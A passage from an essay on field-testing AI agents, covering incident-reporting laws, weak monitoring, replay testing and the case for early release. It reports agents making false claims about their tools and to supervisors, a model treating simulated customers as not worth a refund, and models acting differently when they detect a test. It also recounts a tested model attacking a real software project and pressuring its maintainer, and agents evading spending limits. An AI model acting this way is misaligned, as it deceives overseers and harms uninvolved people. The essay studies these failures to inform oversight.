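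California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced AI models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The state must also give the public a way to report such incidents. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

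These duties cover only part of the problem. California's definition concerns grave events, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, so thousands of dollars in false invoices would not qualify. The laws are also aimed at companies that develop advanced models, so a small company that rents one and deploys it to make money may have no duty to report anything. Chicago's permits had a similar gap, since they required companies to disclose injuries but not blocked sidewalks.

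Public registers can collect less serious cases, but they are unreliable for counting them. OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, is inconsistent about harm. Its AI-generated summary states that no direct harm has occurred, but the explanation below it states that the system directly led to violations of labor rights. Workers did have complaints, and one barista said that Mona messaged him at all hours of the night and forgot his holiday requests. The entry does not settle the legal question of whether that violated his rights. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) classifies the San Francisco shop as an incident, partly because of Luna's false statements. Registers like this are useful for finding cases to investigate, but they can't give a rate because they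 do not record how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

### Checks that fail for different reasons

Andon Labs used other AI models to monitor its vending agents, because the agents produced far more text than its staff could read. To save money, the company showed each monitoring model only a short stretch of messages. It acknowledges that such a monitor often cannot tell whether an agent's claims are true. One agent had no tool for filling Amazon shopping carts but described one in detail. A monitor that saw only the conversation might have missed the false claim, but comparing the claim with a list of the agent's tools would have exposed it.

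A model from another company may make a better monitor than a copy of the agent, but it may still share the agent's weaknesses if both learned from similar text. A check that doesn't rely on a model helps more. A bank can refuse a payment above a fixed limit however persuasive the agent's reasons are, and a person may recognize an absurd order that two models have approved. But a reviewer who has approved 500 harmless messages may hardly read the next one. Operators can measure this by inserting a few messages that the reviewer should reject.

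### Where the comparison breaks down

Robots share software, so one error can affect many of them, as it did when Coco's robots blocked a Chicago sidewalk. But a company has to build each robot and bring it to a city, whereas it can start thousands of copies of an AI agent within minutes. Each copy can also act much faster than a robot can drive, so a fault might do most of its damage before anyone reads the first complaint. However, the company can stop or correct every copy just as quickly if it has kept control of them.

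Some of the harm AI agents cause is also easier to reverse than a fall like the one in Tempe. Bottleneck Labs, for example, could cancel its agents' invoices. Field trials are therefore easier to defend for an agent that sends invoices than for one that can delete a hospital's records.

Agents' logs can be much fuller than a robot's because they can include written reasoning, which a robot's log lacks. Bottleneck Labs published the complete records of its trial, including 27,053 tool calls and the models' written reasoning about them. In one passage, the Qwen agent considered whether an unsolicited invoice was too aggressive and concluded that it was a legitimate sales action. The written reasoning may be incomplete, however. Andon Labs found that some models gave only their actions unless it told them to summarize their reasons.

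Fuller logs also make it possible to replay an incident. Petersson (2026), in the talk *Vending-Bench*, describes an AI-run radio station that played a song associated with Nazi marches at a listener's request. Because one event can't show how often this would happen, Andon Labs copied the station with its whole history and repeated the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90 percent of the trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. Even zero out of 25 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11 percent, but more repetitions are easy to run. Simulated people replace the real ones after the copied history ends, so this method has the same weakness as replaying a robot's encounter with pedestrians.

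The most unusual difference from robot trials, where the worry is that people will behave unnaturally, is that an AI agent may itself behave differently when it detects a test. Petersson reports that in one simulation, Anthropic's model Fable considered withholding a refund for a defective product because the customer was simulated and could not be harmed. Good behavior in a test may be equally misleading if the model would behave worse with real customers. This weakens the evidence from laboratories and so strengthens the case for field trials.

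A laboratory test can also turn into a field trial by accident. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an Anthropic model with internet access on and some safeguards off. The model took harmful actions against a real software project and pressured its maintainer, who was not involved in the test. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no harm resulted. Researchers replayed the scenario and found that telling the model the target was real did not make it attack less often. Newer models attacked less but remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much they had improved.

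### Learning by release

Those who favor early release argue that nobody can foresee how an agent will behave among real people. Anthropic concludes from its shop that simulations "only get you so far". Andon Labs wants to expose problems before they can cause widespread harm, and in September 2026 it announced it would open its platform for autonomous businesses to others to allow many more experiments. In this view, waiting is worse because the same weaknesses will then appear later, in more capable agents that have more to do.

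The robot trials support this argument for problems that are frequent, mild and reversible. Starship would not have discovered in a laboratory that strangers help its robots, and Anthropic would not have discovered the onion contract. But opening a platform to many operators gives up some of the control that makes a small trial safe. Andon Labs formally employs the people who work for its agents and says it would have stepped in if Mona had offered poor pay, but another operator might not.

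However, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error cannot work for a disaster that leaves no one to learn from it. Trials are also unsuitable for some harms well short of extinction. If a harm is so bad that society would tolerate it at most once in a billion tasks, a developer would need 3 billion clean tasks to rule out a higher rate, and a failed trial would cause the harm itself. An agent that could attack a power grid or help someone make a biological weapon should not be released to find out whether it will.

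The two sides disagree less about a shop than about where to draw the line, and a single agent can fall on both sides of it depending on what it is allowed to do. A developer could release an agent early with a small budget and a list of approved contacts, but withhold hacking tools from the same model until there is better evidence. That evidence would have to come from milder warning signs in ordinary use and from isolated tests, though the UK incident shows that isolation is hard to achieve.

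Such warning signs are equivalent to near misses. A developer could count how often an agent tries to get around a limit, makes a false statement to its supervisor or contacts someone it should not. Like the encounters on the Flagstaff campus, these events are common enough for a developer to compare two versions of an agent or two settings. But Gehrke and colleagues could not say how many near misses occur for each injury, and nobody yet knows how many times agents evade spending limits before a catastrophe occurs.
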